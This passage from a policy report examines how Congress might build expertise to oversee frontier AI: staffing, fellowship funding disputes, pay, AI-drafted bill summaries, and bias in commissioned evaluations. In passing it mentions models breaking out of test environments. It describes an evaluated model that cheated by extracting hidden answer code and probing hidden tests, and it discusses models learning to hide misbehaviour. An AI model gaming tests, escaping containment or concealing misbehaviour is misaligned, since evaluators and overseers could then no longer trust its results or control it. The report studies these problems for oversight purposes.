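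GAO's record on AI gives some support to this argument. None of its three assessments of generative AI focused on whether people could lose control of a model, and its horizon-scanning papers have not covered frontier AI. Specialists on the intelligence, commerce and defence committees would probably have chosen different topics to study. They might still have missed the signs that OpenAI's models were breaking out of test environments, because those signs were in company records that Congress did not have. Baumgartner and Jones's argument also doesn't justify doing without a central office, since somebody still has to solve a problem once a committee has noticed it.

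Competing advisers can correct each other's mistakes if they see each other's work. When a Republican aide and a Democratic aide negotiate the same clause, each has a reason to look for errors in the other's claims. Private advice doesn't get this check, so a member who hears from one confident aide that watermarks are impossible to remove may repeat it in public before anyone objects.

Experts close to the drafting have also become more valuable because the courts now give Congress less room for loose wording. Caputo (2026) explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law in 2024, and that it requires Congress to authorise major policies clearly. In June 2026 the Court also ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. If Congress now leaves "frontier model"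 vague and relies on an agency to work out the details, a developer has a better chance of defeating the agency in court.

Dispersed experts should also be harder to abolish or silence. When Republican senators complained about the CRS report on tax rates, CRS withdrew it for everyone. A complaint to one senator's office would not have stopped an economist in another. In 1995, OTA lost its entire staff, while House committees kept 1,258 people. But the committees also lost 689, more than three times as many as had worked at OTA, so dispersal shouldn't be relied on too much for protection.

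### The case against

The most obvious problem is that experts leave. A fellow who arrived for a year in January 2026 would have seen the Great American AI Act from its first draft to the split between its sponsors, but would leave just as the new Congress took up the subject again. When GAO's analysts leave, their colleagues still have the files and GAO has published the results, whereas an aide's knowledge may survive only in a few private memos.

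Access to experts is also very uneven. The House has 441 members' offices, including those of non-voting delegates, and the Senate has 100. Giving each office one AI specialist would mean hiring 541 people, more than three times GAO's whole science and technology team in 2024. So most offices will not have an expert, and the member who casts the deciding vote in committee may be among those without one.

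The offices that do have experts often duplicate each other's research. If the whole Great American AI Act had gone to eight committees, each could have spent weeks finding out what an auditor of frontier models can test. A select committee on AI would let the House pool some of that knowledge. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January 2027, had not ruled one out, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen members have joined the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, where they can share what they learn, but a caucus cannot subpoena a company or amend a bill.

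Party affects who gets an expert and what the expert is free to say. Since 1977, Senate committees have had to divide their staff roughly in proportion to the parties' seats and give the minority at least a third of the staff money, according to the U.S. Senate's history of its staffing. This ensures that the minority can hire someone, but when a chamber changes hands, as both will in January, the losing party has to give up staff, even good ones. A member may also stop consulting an aide who keeps finding that the member's bill won't work. Members who hear from both parties' aides can partly allow for their bias, which is easy to guess.

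### Fellows

Congress has met some of its need for specialists with fellows, whose pay often comes from outside Congress. TechCongress, a nonprofit, placed 15 technologists in House and Senate offices and committees in 2026 (TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*). They advise on AI, cybersecurity, export controls and other subjects. One, an engineer with machine learning experience, works for the majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another, a former cryptography architect at LinkedIn, joined the office of Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat (TechCongress' *january 2026 congressional innovation fellows*).

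The Horizon Institute for Public Service, another nonprofit, funds people to work full-time for one or two years in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks, according to a notice posted at Rutgers. It pays their salaries, and their hosts supervise the work (Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*). The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

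In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI specialists in the Senate for a year. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists their hosts as the Banking Committee and senators Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds. The specialists had worked in universities, federal agencies and technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google.

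The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career staff who already work in Congress or the administration, Transformer reports. These staff know how a bill becomes law and may stay after the course ends, but they will learn less about AI than an engineer already knows. The foundation also helps to run a network for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, so some of the teaching comes from the firms that Congress is supposed to oversee.

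Fellows tend to go to offices that are already active on AI. In autumn 2023, Heinrich and Rounds each had a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow, according to Politico, as quoted in The New American. Both senators were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, with AI legislation. Wyden, who had an AAAS fellow in 2023, now has a TechCongress fellow. Placing fellows in the offices that shape legislation makes sense if the aim is to improve a particular bill, but it does little for the hundreds of members who will only vote on it. It also explains why critics were so interested in who was paying for the fellows.

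### The dispute over who pays

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) explains that Open Philanthropy was Horizon's initial funder and had also been an early backer of OpenAI.

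Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was putting its own people into Congress to write the rules for its field, which he called a conflict of interest. Other critics feared that the fellows would get Congress to concentrate on long-term dangers and neglect "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms" (Politico, quoted in Fortune 2023).

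Horizon replied that its programme was not meant to advance particular policies and that it did not screen applicants for ideology. Its founder told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on. The institute also says it accepts no money from companies or governments, according to fundsforNGOs. These are reasonable protections against a funder giving orders, but they do less to prevent skewed recruitment. A programme can recruit people who worry about catastrophic risk without asking their opinions, by advertising where they will see it.

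The commercial conflict is clearer at AAAS. It told Politico that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together supplied about 35 per cent of the operating funds for its six AI fellows, and that foundations, nonprofits and individuals provided the rest (Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*). All five companies had an interest in what the Senate did about AI, and the programme's managers have a reason not to annoy companies whose money they may want next year, although no single company could dictate to a fellow through a pooled fund.

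A fellow can also have ties to a company that does not fund the programme. Senator Richard Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The fellow who helped Heinrich's office support the Senate AI Caucus had worked for Nvidia, according to Open Philanthropy. Ruling out everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. It seems more useful for the host to ask whether a fellow still owns shares in the company or expects to return to it.

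There is little evidence that fellows have changed policy. Politico showed that they had access to important offices, but access doesn't show that they shaped any particular clause in a law. Senator Blumenthal was proposing a licensing scheme for AI while employing a former OpenAI worker, but he could have got the idea from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had recommended licensing in public testimony to Blumenthal's subcommittee that May. Congress has not passed the scheme.

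The FRONTIER Act does not fit the second complaint very well either. It deals with catastrophic risk, which the critics said would distract Congress from regulating large companies, yet its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. The critics could answer that these developers already support disclosure and outside audits, as Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena, and that the bill as introduced would free them from some state laws. That answer has some merit as an objection to the bargain in the bill, but it does not show that fellows produced that bargain.

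Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer he sees the fellowships as broadly positive, but asked why Congress relies on the technology sector for people it could hire itself. Congress has done so at least once. After TechCongress started a fellowship in 2020 to help Congress move its work online, the House created and funded its own Digital Service. TechCongress hopes to repeat this with a new AI safety fellowship.

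The Great American AI Act draft included a safeguard for federal agencies that used outside fellows, contractors or consultants for AI work. Before the work began, that person and the head of the agency would both have had to certify that the person would not perform work that only the government should do. Trahan's summary lists no equivalent for fellows in Congress.

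## Can a legislature hire and keep people who understand frontier AI?

Congress can afford good AI specialists, but probably few of the people who build frontier models. GAO and CRS normally cap pay below executive rank at $197,200 a year. Transformer reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies offer salaries and shares far beyond what Congress could pay.

### Pay and turnover

GAO (2026) lists salaries of $127,582 to $197,200 for senior analysts in Washington. CRS has the same maximum. Library of Congress' *Supervisory Librarian, Head, Reference and Instruction* (2026), a vacancy notice for a CRS manager, lists $169,279 to $197,200 at the top grade of the ordinary civil service scale.

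Committees and members' offices can legally pay more. Both chambers tie their maximum staff salary to a rate on the executive branch's pay scale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Salaries and Allowances* (2025). That rate is $228,000 for 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Members have earned $174,000 since 2009, so an expert aide could earn up to $54,000 more than a member.

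Most aides earn much less than the maximum. The House staff medians below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025), and a companion report covers the Senate. Both report 2024 pay in 2025 dollars.

| Post | Median pay |
|---|---|
| Legislative assistant, House member's office | $78,605 |
| Legislative director, House member's office | $120,715 |
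| Professional staff member, House committee | $120,873 |
| Professional staff member, Senate committee | $111,404 |
| Senior professional staff member, House committee | $153,127 |
| Senior professional staff member, Senate committee | $154,554 |

Raising the legal maximum would therefore do little for members' offices, where the budget limits salaries more than the maximum does. For fiscal 2026, Senate appropriators proposed giving each senator $677,100 for legislative assistance, exactly enough to pay three people the 2025 maximum of $225,700. A senator who paid one AI expert that much would have two-thirds of the money left for every other subject, unless they drew on the rest of the office budget.

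Pay at AI companies is harder to establish. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used pay data from two salary websites to estimate how specialised various auditing jobs are. One site gave average pay for a deep learning engineer as $150,000, and the other gave $182,000. GAO could match either figure, although both are two years old and cover many kinds of employers. An experienced researcher at a frontier developer is likely to earn far more, especially if the company's shares are rising.

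The UK government decided that it could not recruit frontier AI specialists on normal civil service pay. Transformer reports that the government exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual pay limits, but does not say how much the institute pays. The exemption helps ministers more than Parliament, which now has to compete for the same specialists with an institute that can outbid it.

A low pay ceiling also makes it hard to reward people who stay. At GAO's office in Oakland, near many of the AI companies, pay in one senior band starts at $196,809 and stops at $197,200. Someone who joins that band can receive at most $391 in raises unless Congress lifts the ceiling or GAO promotes them to an executive post.

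Low pay probably drives some experts away, but there is little data on how many. GAO's budget request gives staff totals but no turnover rate. The recent fall in its workforce is a poor measure of how many people leave over pay, because it mainly reflects a flat budget. The reports on congressional pay do not count departures either, but they show that median pay for professional staff on Senate committees fell by 18 per cent in real terms in one year. Perhaps experienced people left and lower-paid ones replaced them, but a change in which staff held that title could also explain the fall.

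### Which jobs need a frontier researcher?

The Congressional Research Service advertised for an AI analyst who knew the history of AI policy and could explain complex material to nontechnical readers. A good generalist could do that job. Most questions from members' offices also need someone like that, because even an excellent engineer is little help to a busy aide if they can't explain an AI agent in two paragraphs.

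It takes more training to critically read evaluations, which test what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Someone with a background in another quantitative science could learn within months to ask who chose the tasks, how many attempts the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and what result would have counted as a failure. That person would have noticed that nobody outside OpenAI had tested its claim about production guardrails.

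Judging whether the testers tried hard enough is harder. A model's score depends on the instructions, tools and time they give it, so a low score on a hacking test may mean that the model cannot hack or that the testers gave up early. A company that wants to release the model has a reason to accept that it cannot hack. Someone who has recently worked with similar models is much more likely to tell the difference, and one or two such people could check the most important evaluations for a whole legislature.

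Stein and colleagues assume that examining one threat from a model could take up to a dozen auditors, though they call their staffing estimates rough. They compared nine American and European auditing systems, in fields such as aviation, medical devices and finance, and found that public bodies that did their own examinations of complex products needed mostly technical staff. At the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, technical specialists make up more than 70 per cent of audit teams.

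The same comparison found that a public body can have less specialized staff if it supervises private auditors. Under a law that relies on licensed auditors, like the draft Great American AI Act, Congress would need people who could tell whether the licensing worked, but it could leave most of the testing to others.

A legislature doesn't have to hire from AI laboratories for security, legal or economic work on AI. For security questions, such as how to contain a model during testing, experience defending networks and investigating break-ins matters more than experience training frontier models. Legal work on AI bills needs lawyers who can write definitions that a court will uphold, and a technical colleague who can warn them when a definition doesn't match any real system. An economist can estimate how much an audit would cost a developer, or whether a threshold of $500 million in revenue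 would lead companies to restructure to stay below it.

Kevin Kosar told Transformer that a congressional office would not get people at the cutting edge, but could get people who know far more than the average legislator. Such people seem good enough for most of the work. A legislature that wants to run its own tests would need at least a few people at the cutting edge, and would have to give them AI systems to test.

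### What staff need besides pay

A researcher with access only to the public version of a model, which testers call black-box access, can learn how it answers questions but not much about why. White-box access lets testers examine the model's internal workings, including its weights, and grey-box access falls between the two. Stein and colleagues conclude that in-depth evaluations might require grey-box or white-box access, and that auditors may also need to see a company's facilities, security systems and records of use.

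GAO and CRS have no general right to any of this, and a committee subpoena is a slow way to get the daily working access that testers need. In the systems that Stein and colleagues studied, aviation and medical device regulators can demand information whenever they choose, while some other public bodies can do so only if they suspect a problem. A legislature could give an executive regulator the stronger right by law and require it to share its results with committees.

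A small legislative team could do useful work without a company's permission. Stein and colleagues suggest that auditors develop their tests on open models and transfer them to closed ones later. Doing this could keep the team's skills current and show it which tests are easy to fool. The team still would not know whether a closed model would pass until somebody with access ran the tests.

Computing power and model access cost money as well. METR got $400,000 worth of model access free for its Hugging Face inquiry. Paying for that access would cost a legislature more than an average GAO employee does in a year, while accepting it free would mean relying on a favour from the company under investigation.

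Some of the work also requires a security clearance, because a detailed account of a model's flaws can help someone misuse it. Stein and colleagues recommend requiring clearances for grey-box and white-box audits of highly capable models. A new expert may have to wait for a clearance before seeing the relevant evidence, which is a particular problem in a one-year appointment.

### What a given budget would buy

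Brown asked Congress for a total GAO budget of $910.3 million in fiscal 2027 to support the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, or about $284,000 per person. Roughly $233,000 of that is pay and benefits, and the rest covers computers, buildings and other costs.

The table applies both averages to three possible budgets: the $6 million last sought to revive OTA, the $45 million that OTA's final budget would be worth today, and the $100 million that Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent office would now need. The last row instead shows the cost of one specialist for every voting member of Congress. The final column assumes that AI experts cost $400,000 each, a figure chosen only to illustrate the effect if they cost much more than GAO's average employee.

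| | At $284,000 each | At $233,000 each (pay and benefits only) | At $400,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 21 people | 26 people | 15 people |
| $45 million | 159 people | 193 people | 112 people |
| $100 million | 353 people | 430 people | 250 people |
| 535 specialists | $152 million | $125 million | $214 million |

At the main average cost per person, $6 million pays for 21 people. If a dozen of them tested models for one threat, nine would be left to answer questions, comment on bills, edit reports and run the office. That budget is enough for a small advisory service but not for a laboratory. Stein and colleagues suggest that public auditing bodies in the United States may need hundreds of staff, which is about the size of the $100 million office. But those bodies would inspect companies, and a legislature does not have to do that job itself.

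GAO's average has several weaknesses as a guide. It covers accountants and office managers as well as scientists, and GAO spreads the cost of its lawyers, computers and managers over more than 3,000 people. A new office of 21 would have to buy some of those services or borrow them from a larger agency. Smaller agencies may also divide their budgets differently. Swagel's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations* puts pay and benefits at 86.6 per cent of the agency's fiscal 2026 request, compared with about 82 per cent at GAO. We can't tell from either share what a team that buys a lot of computing power would spend.

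GAO's average is probably too high for aides in members' offices. Hiring one specialist for each of the 535 members would cost $82 million before benefits and office costs if each earned $153,127, the median salary of a senior professional on a House committee. At the median salary of a House legislative assistant, the total would be $42 million, but Congress would mostly be hiring junior people. Including the six non-voting House members would add about $1.7 million at GAO's average.

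A House office can have up to 18 permanent staff, so an office at that limit would have to give up another post to hire a full-time AI specialist. The rules allow up to four more people if they are part-time, temporary, interns or shared between offices, so several members could share one specialist without giving up a permanent post. But members who want different things from the same bill might not want to share an aide's advice on how to negotiate it.

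### Ways to get better people

The cheapest way for a legislature to get someone with current knowledge is to borrow them from a company or university. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology encourages people in industry to spend a year in the public sector, according to Transformer. A researcher who wouldn't accept GAO's pay for a whole career might accept it for a year. University staff are easier to borrow than company staff because they can usually return to their jobs and are less likely to own shares in an AI developer, but fewer of them have worked on the largest models.

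A one-year fellowship is short for this work, since a newcomer has to learn how a bill moves, win the trust of committee staff and perhaps wait for a clearance. Two-year terms with staggered start dates would preserve more knowledge, because each new fellow would overlap with someone who already knew the job. The permanent staff would also need enough skill to keep using a fellow's notes and tests after the fellow left. Congress already relies on fellows, so adding more short appointments without permanent colleagues would mainly increase turnover.

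Paid on-call experts are well suited to questions that come up a few times a year, such as how to examine a compromised network. Stein and colleagues propose a pool of accredited experts with contracts already in place, so that a public body can call them quickly. NIST, an executive agency, pays experts and consultants at most $629.84 a day, according to its *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026). At that rate, ten experts working 20 days each would cost about $126,000, less than half the average cost of one GAO employee.

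That daily rate is equivalent to a yearly salary of only $164,301, so some of the best people would take the work only if they wanted to help. Many independent AI experts also advise companies, so someone would need to check for conflicts of interest each time an expert is consulted. A pool works best if the legislature has at least one permanent specialist who knows what to ask and can recognise a poor answer.

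Congress could afford higher pay for a small group. Giving 20 specialists an extra $100,000 each would cost $2 million a year before any increase in benefits, or about 0.2 per cent of GAO's planned budget. Congress would have to lift the pay ceiling for those posts and explain why some analysts earned far more than members of Congress and most of their GAO colleagues. The higher pay seems worthwhile for the few jobs that need recent frontier experience, such as judging whether testers tried hard enough, but paying every AI generalist that much would be a waste.

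A legislature can also restrict where its experts work next. An analyst who hopes to join OpenAI in a year has a reason not to embarrass it, and a ban on moving there would weaken that reason. But frontier developers are the obvious next employers for people with these skills, so a broad ban would deter many of the best candidates. A one-year ban would be especially unattractive to someone appointed for a year, since it would last as long as the job. A narrower rule could stop people from joining a company they had personally examined, and the legislature could pay them for the months they have to wait. The rule would also have to cover people who come from a company and expect to return, perhaps by keeping them off any work that concerns that company.

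GAO is also training its existing staff. Under its *AI Strategy* (2026), all employees will learn the basics of AI, including how to audit the systems that federal agencies use. GAO brought back the post of chief technology officer in June, and its managers still have to work out which AI specialists the agency needs. The training should produce more people who can read an evaluation sensibly, but it is unlikely to teach auditors to run one on a frontier model.

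### Can AI tools do some of the work?

CRS, which summarizes the bills that members introduce, tried to use AI on a large backlog of summaries. FedScoop reports that CRS had 12 people writing them when the number of bills introduced this Congress passed 14,000, which is more than 1,100 bills per person.

In March 2024 CRS's interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House subcommittee that the agency was already developing five generative models to draft bill summaries and hoped to use them soon, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). On 25 June 2026 his successor, Karen Donfried, reported that CRS had tested six models over two years. FedScoop reports that the tests covered about 1,000 bills, while Legis1, a political news service, reports 3,000 AI-generated summaries. Both could be right if more than one model summarised the same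 bill.

CRS judged the summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, and fewer than 3 per cent met its standards. Congress had good reason not to publish the rest without a lot of editing.

The result is much weaker evidence about current models. Neither account names the six models or gives their separate scores. If testing began around the time of Newlen's testimony, some of the models were probably more than two years old by the hearing, and AI models have improved a great deal since. The overall figure could hide a recent model that did fairly well among older ones that failed almost every time, or all six could have done badly.

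It is also unclear whether a summary failed only if it got the law wrong, or also if it left out a minor clause. Neither account reports how many first drafts by human analysts would have passed the same check, or how long an analyst took to correct an AI draft. The correction time matters most to a manager, because a tool that almost never produces finished text could still save half the work, or its drafts could take longer to correct than a summary takes to write.

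Congress has already seen the second outcome elsewhere. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) relays a Politico report that members are sending AI-written bills to the House's nonpartisan drafters. The drafters spend much longer reviewing and rewriting these bills, and it might be quicker to start from scratch. So members' offices can increase the demand for human experts by using AI to write more bills.

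CRS has since divided the job into smaller steps. Donfried told members that AI could identify bills heading for a vote so that analysts would summarise those first, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. CRS also uses AI to write code for charts and to analyse public comments on regulations. Mistakes in these tasks are usually easier to spot than a wrong statement in a fluent summary.

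CRS plans to spend 12 months of fiscal 2027 comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. It could learn more this time by giving the same bills to the tools and to its analysts, having reviewers mark the drafts without knowing who wrote them, and recording how long each draft took to correct. It should also publish the version of each model it used, since a company may replace a model before the comparison ends.

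Using AI well will require staff. CRS wants an extra $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and AI developers, so it would have to compete with other employers for them. The Library of Congress has separately asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Part of the reason is confidentiality. The free versions of chatbots are not closed systems, so CRS cannot put members' private questions into them, according to Legis1.

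A closed system would keep analysts' questions confidential, but several of the tools CRS plans to test come from companies that Congress is trying to regulate. An analyst who asks Claude to assess a bill that Anthropic drafted cannot easily tell whether Claude is biased in the company's favour. Comparing answers from rival companies' models would catch some mistakes, but not a bias that all the models shared, such as one against rules that every developer dislikes. A legislature still needs people who can analyse such questions without AI.

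## How do commissioned technical reports become biased, and what reduces it?

A report is biased if it leans towards one side for reasons other than the evidence, which can happen without anybody lying. Staff and outside authors make dozens of choices between a legislature's request and the finished text. Few readers see these choices, and people with a stake in the outcome can try to influence them. Authors who share an outlook can also slant a report without noticing.

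### Where bias enters

The wording of a request can largely determine the answer. A report on whether an audit rule would slow American developers down will tend to list the rule's drawbacks, while a report on whether it would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face will tend to list its benefits. Either report could be accurate and still mislead a committee deciding whether to pass the rule. OTA's taggants study mostly avoided this problem because the two senators asked about safety, effectiveness, cost and alternatives in the same letter.

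People who commission a report can often guess what particular authors will conclude, so they can influence its findings by choosing the authors, without giving instructions. The choice of authors on frontier AI is narrow because many of the people who understand the models have worked for developers or have argued publicly for or against regulating them. The dispute over who pays congressional fellows was partly about this kind of selection.

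Analysts then need evidence, which the developer may supply on its own terms. In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI provided two versions of the model, access to its unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says both sides understood that these staff would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and readers would have had no way of knowing. METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It had worked under these terms before, since its earlier post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes the same notice.

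Review can bias a report even when every correction is right. A developer can have several lawyers and engineers check a draft line by line, while an academic may read it over a weekend. If the authors fix all the mistakes that hurt the developer and nobody looks as hard for the mistakes that help it, the final version will favour the developer. The choice of reviewers matters too, as it did in the dispute over OTA's missile defence paper.

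Most legislators will read only the summary, or a news story based on it. A finding that held under two of five assumptions can easily appear there without its qualifications, and the omitted qualifications may all favor the same side.

Even an accurate report can mislead readers because of its timing. A sponsor who controls the release date can publish a helpful study the week before a vote and hold an unhelpful one until the week after. Political pressure can have a similar effect, as when CRS withdrew its 2012 tax report until after the election. Reports can also go out of date. POST corrects factual errors but does not normally update a briefing when new information appears, so a member could mistake last year's account of AI agents on its website for a current one.

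### One AI model, three estimates

Assumptions are harder to spot because they often look like clerical details. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR tried to find the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

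GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR then had to decide how to count these attempts:

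| Attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense because the model did not do the work METR set. But a model that can break into its own marking scheme clearly has some skill, and a legislator worried about hacking would want to know about it. Leaving the attempts out avoids choosing between these views, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The wording of the instructions can also affect how much a model cheats, so METR had influenced the result before it scored any attempts.

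Suppose a law placed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but covered under either of the other two. Lobbyists on both sides could quote genuine METR figures, and a developer might quote a high figure to customers and the low one to regulators.

METR published all three estimates and said that none was robust. It still concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, partly because of the long-term trend in AI and partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The company's own evidence therefore helped support the reassuring conclusion, and readers can see this because METR disclosed it. A committee that received only the figure of 11.3 hours would not know to question it.

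METR also had to interpret the cheating. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that visibly misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. This argument is reasonable, but another expert could see the same cheating mainly as a warning.

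### Advice from an expert with a stake

Economists have studied how much someone can learn from an adviser who knows more and wants something slightly different. The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

Suppose that a developer knows its AI model's level of safety, θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the legislature thinks every value equally likely. The legislature decides how much freedom to give the developer, *a*, also from 0 to 1, and wants *a* to equal θ. The developer wants a little more freedom, θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The legislature loses (*a* − θ)² and the developer loses (*a* − θ − *b*)². Because the losses are squared, one big mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size. The developer can say anything without penalty, and the legislature cannot check whether it is true.

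If the legislature believed exact figures, the developer would add *b* to the true one. The legislature would learn to subtract *b*, the developer would then add more, and soon the figures would mean nothing. A vaguer statement can still be believable. Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert will in effect reveal only which of several ranges contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in part of the proof and repaired it, and the result stands.)

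The ranges must be set so that the developer never gains by naming the wrong one. When the legislature hears a range, its best decision is the midpoint. If the truth lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges, the developer must be indifferent between naming either one, or it would misreport cases close to the boundary. The developer's preferred decision in that case is the boundary plus *b*, so this point must be halfway between the two midpoints. Each range is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it.

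If the lowest of *N* ranges has length *w*, their total length is *Nw* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), and this has to equal 1. Since *w* must be more than zero, *N* messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. For a bias of 1/20, that expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the most the developer can credibly send:

| What the developer says | Where the truth lies | The legislature's decision |
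|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Fairly safe" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Safe" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

"Safe" covers more than half of the scale, while "unsafe" is quite precise, so a legislature should learn more when a developer admits that something is unsafe than when it offers reassurance.

The number of credible messages falls as the bias grows. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) restates Crawford and Sobel's thresholds, which allow at most three messages for a bias from 1/24 up to 1/12, and two for a bias from 1/12 up to 1/4. At 1/4 or above, the legislature learns nothing from the developer. But a mildly biased expert is well worth hearing. With a bias of 1/20, the expert's advice reduces the legislature's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016.

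Three messages is only the maximum. The theorem, as stated in lecture notes from Columbia University, also allows stable outcomes with fewer messages, including just one. If legislators assume that everything a company says is worthless, the company has no reason to say anything useful, and this situation can persist.

### Opposing experts and committees

*A model of expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, adds a second expert who speaks after the first. In the model, consulting both experts always helps when their biases are opposed and never helps when they are biased in the same direction. Roughly, an expert with the opposite bias has a reason to correct an exaggeration, while one with the same bias would rather let it pass. A single round of advice still cannot reveal everything the experts know, but a longer debate in which they can reply sometimes can.

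If three developers all wanted a weaker audit rule than a committee did, the committee would thus learn little more from hearing all three than from hearing one. It would learn more if it replaced two of them with a group that wanted a stricter rule than the committee did, even if that group was just as biased.

The political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel used similar models in the late 1980s to explain why legislatures give power to committees. Committee members know more about their subject than the whole chamber does, but they may want different things. Under an open rule, the chamber can amend a committee's bill freely. Under a closed rule, it must choose between a committee member's proposal and the existing law. The closed rule gives committee members more of what they want, which can motivate them to learn more and use what they know.

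In the developer example, the legislature might do better by giving up some control. If it let the developer decide, the decision would always be wrong by 0.05, for a squared error of 0.0025, much lower than the 0.016 it gets by listening and then deciding for itself. This explains why a chamber might accept a committee's slightly slanted bill. The advantage disappears if the bias is large, however, and the example does not imply that OpenAI should write its own rules.

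Gilligan and Krehbiel extended this in 1989 to a committee whose two members disagree. Krishna and Morgan revised their results in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001). They found that the chamber can get all the information from a mixed committee under an open rule, while a closed rule always wastes some. If both members are biased the same way, neither rule gets all their information, but a closed rule does better than an open one. The result for mixed committees requires members to predict very exactly how the chamber would react to conflicting advice, which seems a lot to ask of real politicians.

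*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) reports a laboratory test of the 1989 theory. Participants who played biased committee members still gave useful information, which improved the legislature's decisions. This supports the general idea, though the participants had no voters or donors to please.

### What the models leave out

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the legislature can't verify what the expert says, but a real developer can hand over logs and let outsiders test its AI systems. A developer with good evidence of safety has a strong reason to share it, so a legislature may be right to treat silence as a bad sign. Witnesses can also be prosecuted for lying to Congress, and experts who mislead a committee may not be invited back. These pressures probably make real experts more honest than the expert in the model.

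Other omissions make the problem look easier than it is. The model assumes that the expert knows the truth, but METR could not determine GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon even with all the data from its tests. The model also assumes that the legislature knows the size and direction of the bias, but nobody could quantify the bias of a researcher who owns shares in one developer, has friends at another and has written a book in favour of regulation.

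The models also assume that bias is strategic, but an author may sincerely believe a slanted conclusion. They assume that the legislature has a fixed question and wants to know the answer, but a member who has already promised to support or oppose a bill may want a report that justifies the promise.

### Reports paid for by the maker

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsors affect research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach an overall conclusion that favoured it. If 60 of 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 76 of 100 company-sponsored studies would.

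Common research flaws did not explain the difference. Cochrane found no difference in how well the two groups of studies allocated patients to treatments, followed them up or reported the planned outcomes. The company-sponsored studies were better at keeping people from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias entered during the write-up.

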